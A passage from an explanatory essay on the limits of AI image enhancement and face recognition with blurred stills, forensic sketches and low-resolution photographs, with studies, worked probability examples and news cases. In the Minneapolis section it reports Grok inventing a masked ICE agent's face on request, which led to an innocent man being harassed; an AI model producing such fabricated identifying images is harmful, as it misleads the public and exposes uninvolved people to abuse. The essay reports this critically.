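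Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 programs that enlarge pictures fourfold, and none combined very low distortion with very high realism. But only programs near the theorem's limit must trade one for the other. A program further from the limit can improve both, so the theorem is no reason to expect newer restorers to be less accurate than older ones.

Cohen and colleagues extended the argument from error to uncertainty. They start from the uncertainty about the source that remains for someone who has the copy, which no method can reduce:

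N(X|Y) = (1/2πe) e^(2h(X|Y)/d)

In this formula, h(X|Y) is the entropy of the source given the copy, and d is the number of dimensions, such as the pixel values in an image. N behaves like a variance, and equals the variance for a single normally distributed number. Cohen and colleagues prove that the uncertainty in a restorer's error is at least N(X|Y), and at least 2N(X|Y) when the restorer is perfectly realistic.

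Suppose the distance between the man's eyes is uncertain in the blurred still, with a normal distribution and a variance of 4 mm². A restorer that always uses the average of the possible distances has an error variance of 4 mm². One that picks a distance at random from that distribution has an error variance of 8 mm², because the random choice adds its own variation to the original uncertainty. This extra error affects someone who measures the eyes in the restored face and treats the result as the true distance, but not someone who ignores the restoration and uses the still.

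Cohen and colleagues tested programs that enlarge photographs or fill in missing parts. As the theory predicts, none achieved both low uncertainty and high realism. The true uncertainty is very hard to estimate for whole images, so they used an upper bound instead, which makes the experiments less precise support for the theorem than the proof.

### Measuring invented detail

Neither theorem quantifies how much a particular restorer invents. Engineers long relied on general image-quality scores, which are nearly useless for measuring this. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, shrank 90 photographs to a quarter of their width and height, then had six generative programs enlarge them again. Two hundred people compared the 540 results with the originals and rated how much each program had lost, changed or made up, ignoring differences in sharpness alone. PSNR, a common pixel-by-pixel score,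 had a correlation of 0.16 with these ratings, and MUSIQ, which scores how good a picture looks without reference to an original, had one of −0.01.

Their own method uses a vision-language model to write questions about the original photograph, such as what a sign says, and compares how strongly the original and the restored version support the same answer. This finds detail that was lost. The method then repeats the comparison with questions written from the restored version, to find detail that was invented. The score had a correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings, and a smaller model trained to predict the score reached 0.66.

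By this measure, plain enlargement (bicubic upsampling), which only interpolates between existing pixels, beat every ready-made generative program on two collections of test photographs. On the first collection it scored 0.99, where lower is better, while the generative programs scored between 1.02 and 1.44. The order was reversed on MUSIQ, where the blurry enlargement scored 26 and the generative programs scored 65 to 70. Choosing a restorer by how good its pictures look would therefore have meant rejecting the most faithful one.

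Developers can reduce the problem. When Ryou and colleagues retrained one of the generative programs with a penalty for invention, its score fell from 1.02 to 0.95, slightly better than plain enlargement, and its pictures also looked better. Before retraining, the program had evidently been short of the theoretical limit.

Generative restorers can change text completely or turn a face into another person's, according to *Hallucination Score* (2025). The paper uses GPT-4o to rate each restored picture from 1 to 5, given the low-resolution input and the original. In a comparison with 11 people who rated 276 pictures, the model's ratings differed from the average human rating about as much as individual people's did. Ryou and colleagues gave the same prompt to a smaller model and found a correlation of 0.54 with human ratings.

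All of these methods need the original photograph, which the shop owner doesn't have. The owner can instead blur the restored face the way the camera did and compare the result with the still. If the two don't match, the restoration conflicts with the evidence. But a match proves little. In the two-face case, both faces blur to the same patch, so the wrong one would pass.

In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness on brain scans. They call an invented detail *intrinsic* if it conflicts with the degraded input and *extrinsic* if it agrees with the input but is wrong. They deliberately produced both kinds in reconstructions of 1,450 scan slices, then degraded the results again and measured the mismatch with the input inside the altered patches. The mismatch was 0.039 for intrinsic inventions, 0.006 for ordinary reconstructions and 0.003 for extrinsic inventions,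 so the extrinsic inventions fitted the input better than the ordinary reconstructions did.

Experts did not reliably notice the inventions either. Two specialists shown a mix of altered and ordinary reconstructions classified them correctly 50.5% of the time. When two experts marked suspect regions in 50 images, they agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two people are a very small sample, and Kim and colleagues had designed the inventions to look plausible. They also trained detectors that don't need the original image, and report that these work on both real restoration failures and manufactured ones.

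For systems that answer questions, the best test of a restoration is whether it changes the answers. *Learning What to Degrade* (2026), a November study of smart glasses, compares a vision-language model's output for a restored picture with its output for the sharp original. Generative restoration sometimes added misleading details, while more cautious restoration sometimes left the decisive detail too blurred to read. The second failure is much safer because the reader can see that the detail is missing.

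### When more pictures help

The inequality applies to a reconstruction made from one copy. If the camera recorded a second frame, that frame is new evidence:

I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁)

The last term is what the second frame adds to the first, and it is never negative. Suppose the man turns his head, and a dark line appears over his left eye in the next frame. If such a line would appear 80% of the time with a scarred face and 20% of the time with an unscarred one, it is four times as probable with the scar. The odds of a scar therefore rise from 1:3 to 4:3, and the probability rises from 25% to about 57%. Ten restorations of the first frame would leave the probability at 25%, even if all ten showed a scar.

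Research on faces supports using several frames. Lab Manager's *Combining Multiple CCTV Images Could Help Catch Suspects* reports experiments by psychologists at Lincoln, York and New South Wales, who merged several pixelated pictures of a person into one average face. Participants judged whether a poor image showed the same person as a good photograph, and they were more accurate when the poor image was the average than when it was a single pixelated picture. Two face recognition programs also did better with the average. Averaging reduces the effects of angle and lighting, which differ between pictures, and keeps what the pictures have in common.

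Newer systems combine frames with a learned prior. *Collaborative Feature Aggregation for Face Super-Resolution and Robust Re-Identification* (2026) describes one that extracts the features shared by a sequence of surveillance images of one person and uses them to guide the restoration. This can help only if all the frames show the same person. The output also mixes what the frames contain with what the model learned from other faces, so the sharper image contains less new evidence than it appears to. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes another such system but acknowledges that reliably recovering identity from a low-resolution face remains hard.

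### When restoration helps a particular model

The data processing inequality limits what the best possible reader could learn from a picture. A real model may fail to use some of the information in the picture, and processing can make that information easier to use. For example, brightening an underexposed frame adds no information but may let people read a street sign.

*Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) studies a strong classifier that approaches the best possible one as its training data grows. It proves that, for any finite amount of training data, some processing step improves this classifier's accuracy. Experiments with denoised and encoded images followed the same trends. On one set of noisy pictures, encoding (converting each image into a more compact representation) helped more than denoising, so the step that most helps a classifier need not be the one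 that makes a picture look cleanest. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019) had already proved that a restorer can't minimise distortion, unnaturalness and classification errors all at once.

Damaging a picture sometimes seems to improve a model's score. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models on several standard tests after adding noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog to the pictures. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures, LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored 23.3 with the clean pictures and 24.4 on average with the damaged ones. LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B gained 0.35 points on science questions with pictures. Xing and colleagues call this the *visual quality paradox* and suggest that damage can suppress irrelevant detail. In LLaVA-v1.5-7B,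 attention concentrated on fewer parts of the picture as the damage grew worse.

The paradox does not contradict the inequality, since a clean picture contains everything needed to make the damaged one. The paradox also appears in only some of the results, and the gains are small enough that chance may explain part of them. Qwen-2.5-VL-3B had the highest clean-picture score on six of the seven measures, and no type of damage improved its score on any of the seven. All three models were less accurate at reading text in damaged photographs, and defocus blur reduced Qwen's score from 77.9 to 54.2. Most questions about a blurred still image resemble this reading task, because the answer depends on fine detail. The models tested are also far weaker than those of late 2026, which may respond differently.

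Xing and colleagues then repaired the damaged pictures with ready-made restorers. After motion blur, restoration raised Qwen's text-reading score from 61.4 to 70.3. After defocus blur, the score barely changed, from 54.2 to 53.9. Restoring the defocused pictures lowered LLaVA-v1.5-7B's MathVista score from 24.4 to 16.6. Some of the other figures look like faults in the test. After restoration, Qwen scored exactly zero on the illustrated science questions for all five types of damage, although random guesses at multiple-choice questions would get some right.

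Their own remedy adjusts the sharpness of each picture, along with a small part of the model's image-reading component, until the model's probabilities are concentrated on fewer answers. This raised accuracy on most tests by 0.1 to 2.7 points. But because the method optimizes for certainty, it will raise the model's confidence whether or not the answer is right, so the added confidence is not evidence that the answer is correct.

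### Minneapolis and Martin County

On January 7, 2026, a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users of X uploaded frames from a bystander's video and asked the chatbot Grok to remove the agent's mask. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that Grok complied and filled in the hidden part of his face. Other versions of the picture showed him smiling or holding his phone differently.

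A mask acts like an extreme version of the blur in the two-face example. Almost no light from the lower half of the agent's face had reached the camera, so a vast number of faces fitted the frame equally well. Grok returned one of them in photographic detail.

The picture circulated with the name Steve Grove. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent involved* (2026) could not establish where the name came from. At least two men with that name received angry messages. One was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The other owned a gun shop in Missouri and told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota, but he did look like the man in the AI picture. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly denied his appeal. News organisations later identified the agent as someone else, and the Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing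 is the latest altered photo* (2026) states that the agent's face didn't match the AI picture. The gun-shop owner's resemblance to an invented face was not evidence against him, but people who thought the picture was a photograph had reason to find the resemblance convincing.

On January 24, federal agents in the same city shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. This time the AI picture, which people shared thousands of times, was made from a real image of the event, a blurry frame from a bystander's video. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compares the two. The general shapes match, but in the enhanced version a kneeling agent has no head or visible hands, a leg merges into a gun on the ground, and the sole of a boot looks like a jagged rock.

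Officials were then disputing whether Pretti had been "brandishing" a gun or whether agents had already taken it from him. The answer depended on who was holding what, which the blur had obscured and the enhancement had filled in. Careful viewers could at least tell from the missing head that the image was unreliable. A better generator might have drawn a plausible head and hands, which would have removed that clue without adding any information about the shooting.

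Police have made the same mistake. In September 2025, Grok produced "enhanced" versions of FBI pictures of a suspect. PolitiFact found that it had replaced the flag design on his shirt with random shapes and distorted his sunglasses. A sheriff's office in Utah shared one version as a "much clearer image of the suspect", and later added that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. The Miami Herald reported that another department published an AI-edited photograph of seized drugs and at first insisted that the garbled lettering on the packaging was real. Its officers had seized the packages and could have checked. In January 2026, police in League City, Texas, used the design program Canva to alter a blurry mug shot. The complaints led to a policy review, according to *League City police to review policies* (Shay, 2026).

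In September 2026, Sheriff Drew Robinson of Martin County, North Carolina, announced that his office would no longer use AI to enhance pictures of suspects (Weston, 2026, *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*). The office had posted an AI-altered image to help identify people connected to a break-in at a speedway, and then taken it down. The rule is sensible for public appeals. The public can't check an altered face against the original frame if the police publish only the altered one, and the person most likely to recognise a suspect may dismiss a picture in which a feature such as the nose is wrong.

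### Invented words in transcripts

Speech passes through the same chain, from speaker to recording to transcript. A speech recognition program has a prior about language, which helps it choose the likelier of two similar-sounding phrases. The prior can also make it produce fluent words where the recording contains only a mumble or the hum of a fridge.

Suppose the shop camera also recorded sound, and the thief muttered something as he left. Two phrases fit the noise, "I'll pay him later" and "I'll pay in a while", and the first is three times as common in ordinary speech. A program that always writes the more common phrase will be wrong a quarter of the time, like the restorer that always draws face A. A transcript hides the problem more completely than a sharpened picture does, because the invented sentence looks like the sentences around it and nothing marks where the sound was poor. An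 AI system that receives only the text can't tell which words came from the speaker. Someone with the recording can listen to that moment again, but running the same program again would not provide independent confirmation.

### Confidence from the earliest copy

For someone who has both the copy and a reconstruction made only from it, the right probability of any claim about the source is the same as it would be without the reconstruction:

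P(claim | Y, Z) = P(claim | Y)

So the user should judge from the earliest copy available, and never raise the estimate because a later version is sharper. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 60% confidence that the jacket in the exported still has a logo, and 95% when it sees an AI-sharpened version. The user should stay at 60%, because the question is about the jacket, and the 95% may be a good estimate only of whether the sharpened picture shows a logo. If only the sharpened version survives, the user should go by the model's past accuracy on similar questions about pictures sharpened in the same way, which was 40% in the earlier example of the neighbour's phone. For the portrait, the earliest record is any notes the artist made of the customer's words, followed by the sketch.

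Restoration can still justify higher confidence when tests have shown that it makes a particular model more accurate on a particular kind of question. For example, Qwen answered about 61% of questions correctly on motion-blurred text without restoration and 70% with it, so its average confidence should match those figures. On defocused text it answered about 54% correctly either way, so its average confidence should be the same with or without restoration, however crisp the restored letters look.

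A system therefore shouldn't restore every poor picture automatically. *CLEAR* (2026) gives a multimodal model a restoration tool and tells it to use the tool only when damage hides a detail that the answer requires. This avoids needless alteration, but it calls for restoration where the detail is most likely to be missing from the input. The instructions also describe the tool as one that will "reveal details that are currently obscured". A safer instruction would have the model keep its first answer and treat anything new in the restored picture as a lead to check. If a logo appears on the sharpened jacket, the model or the user knows where to look, and can examine the same patch of cloth in the original still and in the frames on either side of it. A mark that recurs across these frames and moves with the cloth is evidence of a logo.

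## How much identity survives in sketches and poor photographs

Psychologists have tested how often people recognise police sketches, and engineers have tested how often face recognition programs match them to the right photograph. Success rates are mostly low for sketches made from memory. A poor photograph usually preserves much more of a face, although both people and programs fail to recognise it once too few pixels remain.

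### From the thief's face to the drawing

A *forensic sketch* is a face that an artist draws from a witness's description, without seeing the person or a photograph. The witness must see, remember and describe the face before the artist can draw it, and details can be lost or changed at each stage.

The customer stood near the door at dusk and had no reason to study a stranger. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that people looking at unfamiliar faces rely more on the hair, ears and outline than on the eyes, nose and mouth. Hair is also the easiest of these to change. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026), students learned men's faces from police photographs, and some rejected a genuine picture of a man because his haircut was different.

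A witness's memory loses detail with time, and it can also gain details the witness never saw, for example from another customer's account of the theft. The witness then has to put the face into words, and "thin, with a big nose" fits thousands of men. Many witnesses use comparisons such as "bug eyes", which the artist has to interpret. The artist must also draw a complete face, and the sketch won't show which features the witness remembered and which the artist had to supply.

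A *viewed sketch* is a face drawn while looking at a photograph of the person. The artist may still draw badly, but nobody has to remember or describe the face. Researchers often use viewed sketches because they are easy to produce in large numbers and each one's matching photograph is known from the start. A program's score on them shows how well it can match sketches to photographs, but not how well a face survives a witness's memory.

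### How often people recognise composites

Psychologists use the word *composite* for any face built from a witness's memory, whether an artist draws it or an operator assembles it with software. In the usual test, one group of volunteers looks at a face and makes composites of it, and then people who know the face try to name the composites.

Frowd and colleagues ran two tests of facial composites with trained operators and police-style interviews. In *A forensically valid comparison of facial composite systems* (2005), volunteers made the composites three to four hours after seeing a face, and other people correctly named about 10% of them. In *Contemporary composite techniques* (2005), volunteers studied a photograph of a celebrity for a minute and made the composite two days later. The naming rate was 3% overall and 8% for artists' sketches, the highest of any method tested. Earlier laboratory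 work had found rates of about 20% for the computer systems that British police used. The studies used different faces, so delay may not explain the whole difference, but two days is a realistic wait for a police interview.

An 8% naming rate can still be useful in a public appeal because many people see the picture. Suppose 20 people who know the thief see the sketch, along with 10,000 who don't. At 8%, the police can expect 1.6 correct names. But if 1% of the others name someone they know, the police will also receive 100 wrong names, and each name will have about a 1.6% chance of being right.

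Better interviews can improve composites considerably. Frowd and colleagues reported in 2008 that naming rose from about 9% to 41% when witnesses, after describing the face, also judged its overall character before building the composite. This probably helps because people recognise faces as wholes and recall separate features poorly. Combining composites from several witnesses also helps. In *Four Heads Are Better Than One* (2002), Bruce and colleagues averaged four people's composites of the same face. Raters judged the average a better likeness than the typical single composite, and about as good as the best one. The witnesses made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out, as differences in angle and lighting do when someone averages several camera frames. In the shop case only one customer saw the thief, so the artist cannot use this method.

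### Searching a database with a sketch

Police can also submit a sketch to a face recognition program. The submitted picture of an unknown person is the *probe image*. The program compares it with a *gallery* of photographs of known people, such as mug shots or driving licences, and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then lists the highest-scoring candidates for a person to review.

Klum and colleagues (2013), in *Sketch Based Face Recognition*, used a commercial program to search a gallery of 10,000 people and checked whether the right person was among the top 200. This happened in 4.1% of searches with forensic sketches and 6.7% of searches with software composites. Choosing 200 people at random would have included the right one 2% of the time. For forensic sketches, the likelihood ratio for appearing on the list is therefore

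P(on the list | right person) ÷ P(on the list | someone else) = 0.041 ÷ 0.02 ≈ 2

So being on the list only about doubles the odds that someone is the person in the sketch. Before the search, each person in the gallery had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the right one, assuming that he was in the gallery at all. Afterwards, the 200 candidates share a probability of 4.1%:

0.041 ÷ 200 ≈ 1 in 4,900

If there is only a 50% chance that the thief is in the gallery, the figure drops to about 1 in 9,800. Picking out one person from 10,000 takes 13.3 bits of information, and knowing who was on the list supplied about a hundredth of a bit on average. One program extracted that much from the sketches, which may have contained more.

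In 2014 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested leading programs with viewed sketches and a gallery of 640,000 mug shots. The best program left the right person out of its top 50 in 73.3% of searches, and NIST concluded that sketch searches mostly fail. Yet its results were far better than those for forensic sketches, because random choice would put the right person in the top 50 only about once in 13,000 searches:

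| Sketches searched | Gallery | List | Right person on the list | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a listed candidate is the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic sketches, 2013 | 10,000 | 200 | 4.1% | 2 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Software composites, 2013 | 10,000 | 200 | 6.7% | 3.4 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Viewed sketches, 2014 | 640,000 | 50 | 26.7% | 3,400 | 1 in 190 |

The programs differed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of memory. But a gap this large suggests that most of the loss happens before the artist starts to draw.

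All of these programs are now obsolete. In *CLIP4Sketch*, Jain, Grosz and colleagues (2024) tested a newer one, AdaFace, on sketches of 980 people against a gallery of 10,000 mug shots. AdaFace ranked the right person first in 72% of searches, and in 85% after retraining on 245,376 artificial sketches.

However, 796 of the 980 people came from a collection of artistic drawings paired with photographs. Only 72 came from a forensic collection, which also includes "semi-forensic" sketches that artists draw from their own memory of a photograph. Jain and colleagues report results for each collection at a threshold that accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people. Retraining raised the share of same-person pairs accepted from 66% to 86% for the artistic drawings, but only from 56% to 59% for the forensic collection. For a third collection, of computer-made sketches, the share rose from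 14% to 21%.

Even 59% would be a large improvement on 2013. In a gallery of 10,000, this threshold would let through about ten wrong people, and the right one 59% of the time. If the thief was in the gallery, each candidate would have about a 1 in 18 chance of being him. But this estimate is based on only 72 people and an easier mixture of sketches than police usually have. After retraining, AdaFace also accepted only 35% of correct pairs of ordinary photographs at the same threshold, down from 94%, so the retrained version is unsuitable for searching with both sketches and ordinary photographs.

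Headline figures from other recent work need the same scrutiny. Prasad and Singh (2026) report in *SPOT-Face* that their program ranked the right face first for 88% of sketches, and they recommend it for forensic use. They used a standard collection of 188 viewed sketches and reserved a tenth for testing. No witness had to remember any of these faces, and the collection has fewer than 200 people to choose from.

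### Lookalikes and edited faces

At least half a dozen US police departments permitted face recognition searches with sketches in 2019. A New York detective said in 2018 that his unit had tried such searches and found that "sketches do not work". The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, allowed them but doubted they would succeed.

New York detectives also searched with pictures of people other than the suspect. In April 2017 a shop camera recorded a man who appeared to be stealing beer. His face was pixelated and partly hidden, and a search found no useful match. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. They chose a candidate from the results, and officers eventually arrested someone for the theft. In another case, detectives searched with a picture of a New York Knicks basketball player.

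The first search had reasonably indicated that the picture wasn't good enough. Replacing the picture with a photograph of Harrelson removed this safeguard without adding evidence. The photograph's only connection to the thief was one detective's opinion that the two men looked alike, and the program's scores measured how closely other people resembled Harrelson.

The same unit edited photographs before searching. Detectives pasted a model's closed lips over a suspect's open mouth, replaced closed eyes with open ones from the internet, and mirrored half a face to make a whole one. In one case they used an editing tool to draw a missing cheek and chin, and in another they blended photographs of two people. The program scores the whole picture, so a high score may depend partly on another person's features.

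*Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (Norman and Farid, 2025) tested AI tools that turn faces towards the camera or restore missing detail. Before any editing, the program ArcFace could match a photograph to the same person among six faces 89.5% of the time, where the other five were the most similar people in a large collection. After the six faces were edited, accuracy fell to between 43% and 80%, depending on the tools, although the edited faces often looked better.

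Norman and Farid's best combination of editing tools corrected 32% of the faces that ArcFace had got wrong, but it caused errors in 60% of those ArcFace had got right. They then trained a second program to predict which faces ArcFace would get wrong and edited only those, which raised accuracy to 92.8%. This result is narrow because the right person was always among the six, but it supports the earlier conclusion that systems shouldn't restore every poor picture automatically.

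Police usually have a person review the candidates before they act on a search. If a photograph has been edited, the reviewer can go back to the original and ignore the invented parts, but a sketch has no original. Suppose the customer misremembered the thief's nose as broad, and the program finds an innocent man with a broad nose who otherwise fits the drawing. Careful review will make the mistake more convincing, because the man does match the sketch very well. The reviewer can correct the program's misreading of the drawing, but correcting the customer's memory requires evidence from outside the sketch, such as the man's whereabouts at the time or, in the shop case, the blurred still.

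### The Goodyear portraits

In 2025, police in Goodyear, Arizona, published two AI portraits of the kind in the shop case. For each, officer Mike Bonasera interviewed the witness, drew a sketch by hand and used ChatGPT to turn it into a realistic colour picture. The first showed a man accused of grabbing a young student in April, and the second a man suspected of firing a gun in November. Both carried a notice that the image was AI-generated and did not depict a real person. Neither had led to an arrest when Phoenix New Times published *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts* that winter.

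Bonasera used AI-generated portraits mainly to get the public's attention. He told reporters that most people now ignore a pencil drawing, according to PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025). He first tried the method on old sketches of suspects whom police had since arrested, and Police1's *Ariz. PD uses AI to enhance suspect sketches* reports that the likenesses impressed him, the police chief and the county attorney. *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* notes that the department describes the portraits as investigative tools, not grounds for an arrest.

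Critics object that a realistic picture makes the police seem to know more than they do. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told Phoenix New Times that a sketch has the advantage of being "sketchy", which may be the best that memory of a stranger can provide. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union worried more about portraits with half a dozen small errors, which together could point to someone else, than about portraits that are obviously wrong. Bonasera acknowledged the concern about false certainty.

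The department's trial on old cases can't settle the question. Bonasera and his colleagues knew what the arrested suspects looked like, so they could easily notice similarities and overlook differences. Cases that ended in an arrest may also have had better sketches than most. A fairer test would show the sketch to one group of people who know the suspect and the portrait to another, then count the right and wrong names from each. More attention doesn't make a tip more reliable. If a portrait doubles the number of people who respond to an appeal, the police can expect twice as many right names and twice as many wrong ones.

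The April portrait also showed how easily an invented face can resemble a real person. The day before releasing it, the department had posted AI-made action figures of its officers, and the one of Bonasera looked strikingly like the suspect.

### People and programs with poor photographs

Unlike the sketch, the blurred still was made by light from the thief's face, so a program or a person may be able to match it even when it looks hopeless. Their accuracy depends on both the picture and the faces they have to choose between. Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023), in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, gave two programs the six-face task with the most similar wrong faces they could find. ArcFace scored 82.7% and FaceNet 73.1%, although both had scored at least 95% in earlier tests. In a related test with computer-generated faces, FaceNet's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 94.9% when the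 wrong faces were less similar. A high score may therefore mean only that the wrong faces were easy to rule out.

Merino and colleagues measured how few pixels people need to match faces. They took clear police photographs, with about 100 pixels between the pupils, and shrank some to 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels between the pupils. They enlarged each small picture and paired it with a clear photograph of the same man or a different one. A hundred untrained people saw 320 pairs and judged whether both pictures showed the same man, answering "no", "probably not", "unsure", "probably yes" or "yes". The team made the pairs hard, like the candidates that a search returns, by using ArcFace to find different men who looked alike and photographs of the same man that looked different.

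ArcFace then classified the same pairs, counting two pictures as the same man if their similarity was at least 0.356, a threshold meant to accept one in 10,000 pairs of different people.

| Pixels between the pupils | People: accuracy | People: certainty | ArcFace: accuracy on same-man pairs | ArcFace: accuracy on different-man pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 100% | 93.8% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 100% | 96.9% |
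| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 96.9% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 18.8% | 34.4% |

From 30 pixels down to 5, people's accuracy fell by 30 points and their certainty by less than nine. The certainty score is an average that counts a definite answer as 1, a "probably" as 0.5 and an "unsure" as 0, so it isn't a probability. Still, people seldom chose "unsure" when they should have: the average of 70.7% at 5 pixels means that at most 29.3% of the answers were "unsure".

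This also helps explain the accuracy of 35.9%, which is worse than guessing. The figure seems to count "unsure" as a wrong answer, although for a face this small it may be the best one. Leaving out the largest possible number of "unsure" answers gives

35.9 ÷ 70.7 = 50.8%

When people gave a definite answer at 5 pixels, their calculated accuracy was about 50% at best, no better than a coin toss. At 30 pixels, it was between 66% and 83%.

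Poor pictures make trained experts less accurate too. Merino and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 17 forensic experts compared studio portraits with surveillance pictures. The experts were right 94% to 99% of the time with the best pictures and 45% to 54% with the worst. Unlike the untrained group, they became markedly less certain as quality fell.

ArcFace remained at least 93.8% accurate down to 10 pixels between the eyes, where people no longer did better than chance. Most of the identifying information had evidently survived, but people could not use it. These small pictures came from sharp, well-lit, front-facing photographs, though. A still from the shop camera at the same resolution would also be blurred, poorly lit and compressed, so it would probably be harder to identify.

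### Why false matches can fall as pictures get worse

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, tested several kinds of image damage separately. They generated 50,000 artificial faces and drew a gallery of 167, roughly matched to the racial and gender make-up of the US population. They searched the gallery with 167 other pictures, of which 83 showed someone in it and 84 did not. They altered these pictures by changing the contrast, raising the brightness, adding motion blur, turning the head or lowering the resolution to as little as 1% of the original. The face recognition model, ArcFace, returned every gallery face whose similarity to the search picture passed a fixed threshold. They repeated the whole procedure 256 times with new samples.

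Misses became more common as the pictures got worse, and blur and low resolution increased them more than changes in brightness and contrast did. False matches mostly became less common as quality fell. They were also rarer than misses overall, and their highest rate, which occurred close to the original quality, was about a twentieth of the highest rate for misses.

Cuellar and colleagues suggest that damage to an image naturally filters out matches. A program converts each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar the lists are. With a clear photograph, the right person may score 0.70 and a lookalike 0.40, so both pass a threshold of 0.356. Blur makes the photograph less similar to every clear face in the gallery. If the scores fall to 0.30 and 0.20, neither passes, so the system avoids the false match but also misses the right person.

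Very low contrast and excessive brightness, however, produced many false matches, perhaps because the program has trouble distinguishing washed-out faces. The paper's discussion states that both kinds of error increase with degradation, but its curves for blur and resolution don't fit that claim.

Real police searches would miss the right person more often than this experiment did, because its search pictures were altered versions of the gallery pictures, so the person had the same expression, haircut and age in both. False matches tended to be most common for Black women and least common for white men, and this gap narrowed as the pictures got worse. Black and Asian women generally had the most misses, and that gap widened. A program assigned the race and gender labels, so some may be wrong.

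### Whether a score threshold works as abstention

A fixed threshold lets a system return no candidates, which a ranked list of fixed length does not allow. In the example with scores of 0.30 and 0.20, a system with a threshold would report no match. A system that always lists 50 candidates would put the right person first, followed by 49 innocent people, and the length of the list would not show that all the scores were low.

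Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit was the first known in the US to be based on a mistaken face recognition match. Merino and colleagues describe how Michigan police searched about 49 million photographs using a surveillance picture that they themselves had called poor quality. Two programs each returned a ranked list of 243 candidates, and Williams's expired driving licence was ninth on one of them. His current licence was also among the photographs searched but appeared on neither list. This should have cast doubt on the match, but an analyst still chose him.

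Argueta and colleagues cite an experiment in which Australian government face examiners reviewed lists of 10, 50 or 100 candidates. With longer lists, the examiners made more false identifications and found the right person less often. Another experiment they cite found that more accurate programs can make reviewers less accurate, because the wrong candidates on the list look more like the person being sought.

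But a threshold is a dependable way to abstain only if a given score means the same thing for a poor picture as for a good one. This condition failed in Merino and colleagues' results at 5 pixels, where ArcFace's threshold accepted 21 of 32 pairs of different men, though it should have rejected nearly all of them. It accepted only 6 of the 32 pairs that did show the same man, so passing the threshold was evidence that the men were different. The sample is small and the pairs were unusually hard, yet the same threshold had accepted only 2 of 32 different-man pairs at 10 pixels. A system that relied on the threshold alone would have had no warning that its decisions had gone from nearly always right to mostly wrong.

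Scores that rank faces well for each sketch may not be comparable across sketches. Prasad and Singh's program usually put the right face first, but when they pooled the scores from all their sketches, the AUROC for separating matching from non-matching pairs was only 0.65. For example, the right face might score 0.5 for one sketch, ahead of the others at 0.4, while a wrong face scores 0.6 for another sketch, behind the right one. Both rankings are correct, but any threshold low enough to accept the right face at 0.5 would also accept the wrong face at 0.6.

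Even when a threshold reduces false matches, the remaining matches may be less reliable. Suppose 100 clear pictures produce 95 right matches and 5 wrong ones, while 100 blurred pictures produce 10 right and 2 wrong. Wrong matches fall from 5 to 2, but their share of all matches rises from 5% to 17%. That share, called the selective risk, is what matters to a person whom the system names. The natural filter that Cuellar and colleagues describe is therefore not enough to make a match from a blurred picture trustworthy.

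The size of the gallery also matters. With a threshold that accepts one in 10,000 wrong pairs, a search will produce an average of 0.05 false matches in a gallery of 500, 2.4 in one of 24,000 and 4,900 in one of 49 million. Argueta and colleagues found that the closest lookalike also becomes more similar as the gallery grows. For each of several men, they searched police photographs for the most similar other person. The average similarity of this lookalike was 0.18 in a gallery of 500, 0.25 in one of 5,000 and 0.41 in one of about 24,000. They also used a version of ArcFace, so the typical closest lookalike from the largest gallery would probably have passed the 0.356 threshold, although the two similarity scales may differ slightly.

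They then tested whether the lookalikes would fool witnesses. The 104 participants learned a man's face by sorting photographs and, after a short break, looked at six pictures one at a time. In most of these lineups the man was absent and the best lookalike from a search took his place. Participants picked the lookalike in 8% of lineups when he came from the gallery of 500, 9% when he came from the gallery of 5,000 and 20% when he came from the largest one. In those last lineups, they picked each of the five other men about 8% of the time on average. The participants were students who had studied the faces closely, and the lookalikes stood in for only eight men, so rates in real cases could be quite different.

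A face recognition program can therefore select an innocent man because he looks like the thief, and the witness can then pick him out of a lineup for the same reason. Treating the witness's choice as independent confirmation counts one resemblance twice. Indiana changed its law in 2026 to prevent this. If police there use face recognition to identify a suspect, they may not hold a lineup unless other evidence also suggests that the person committed the crime.

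## How witnesses adjust their confidence after a poor view

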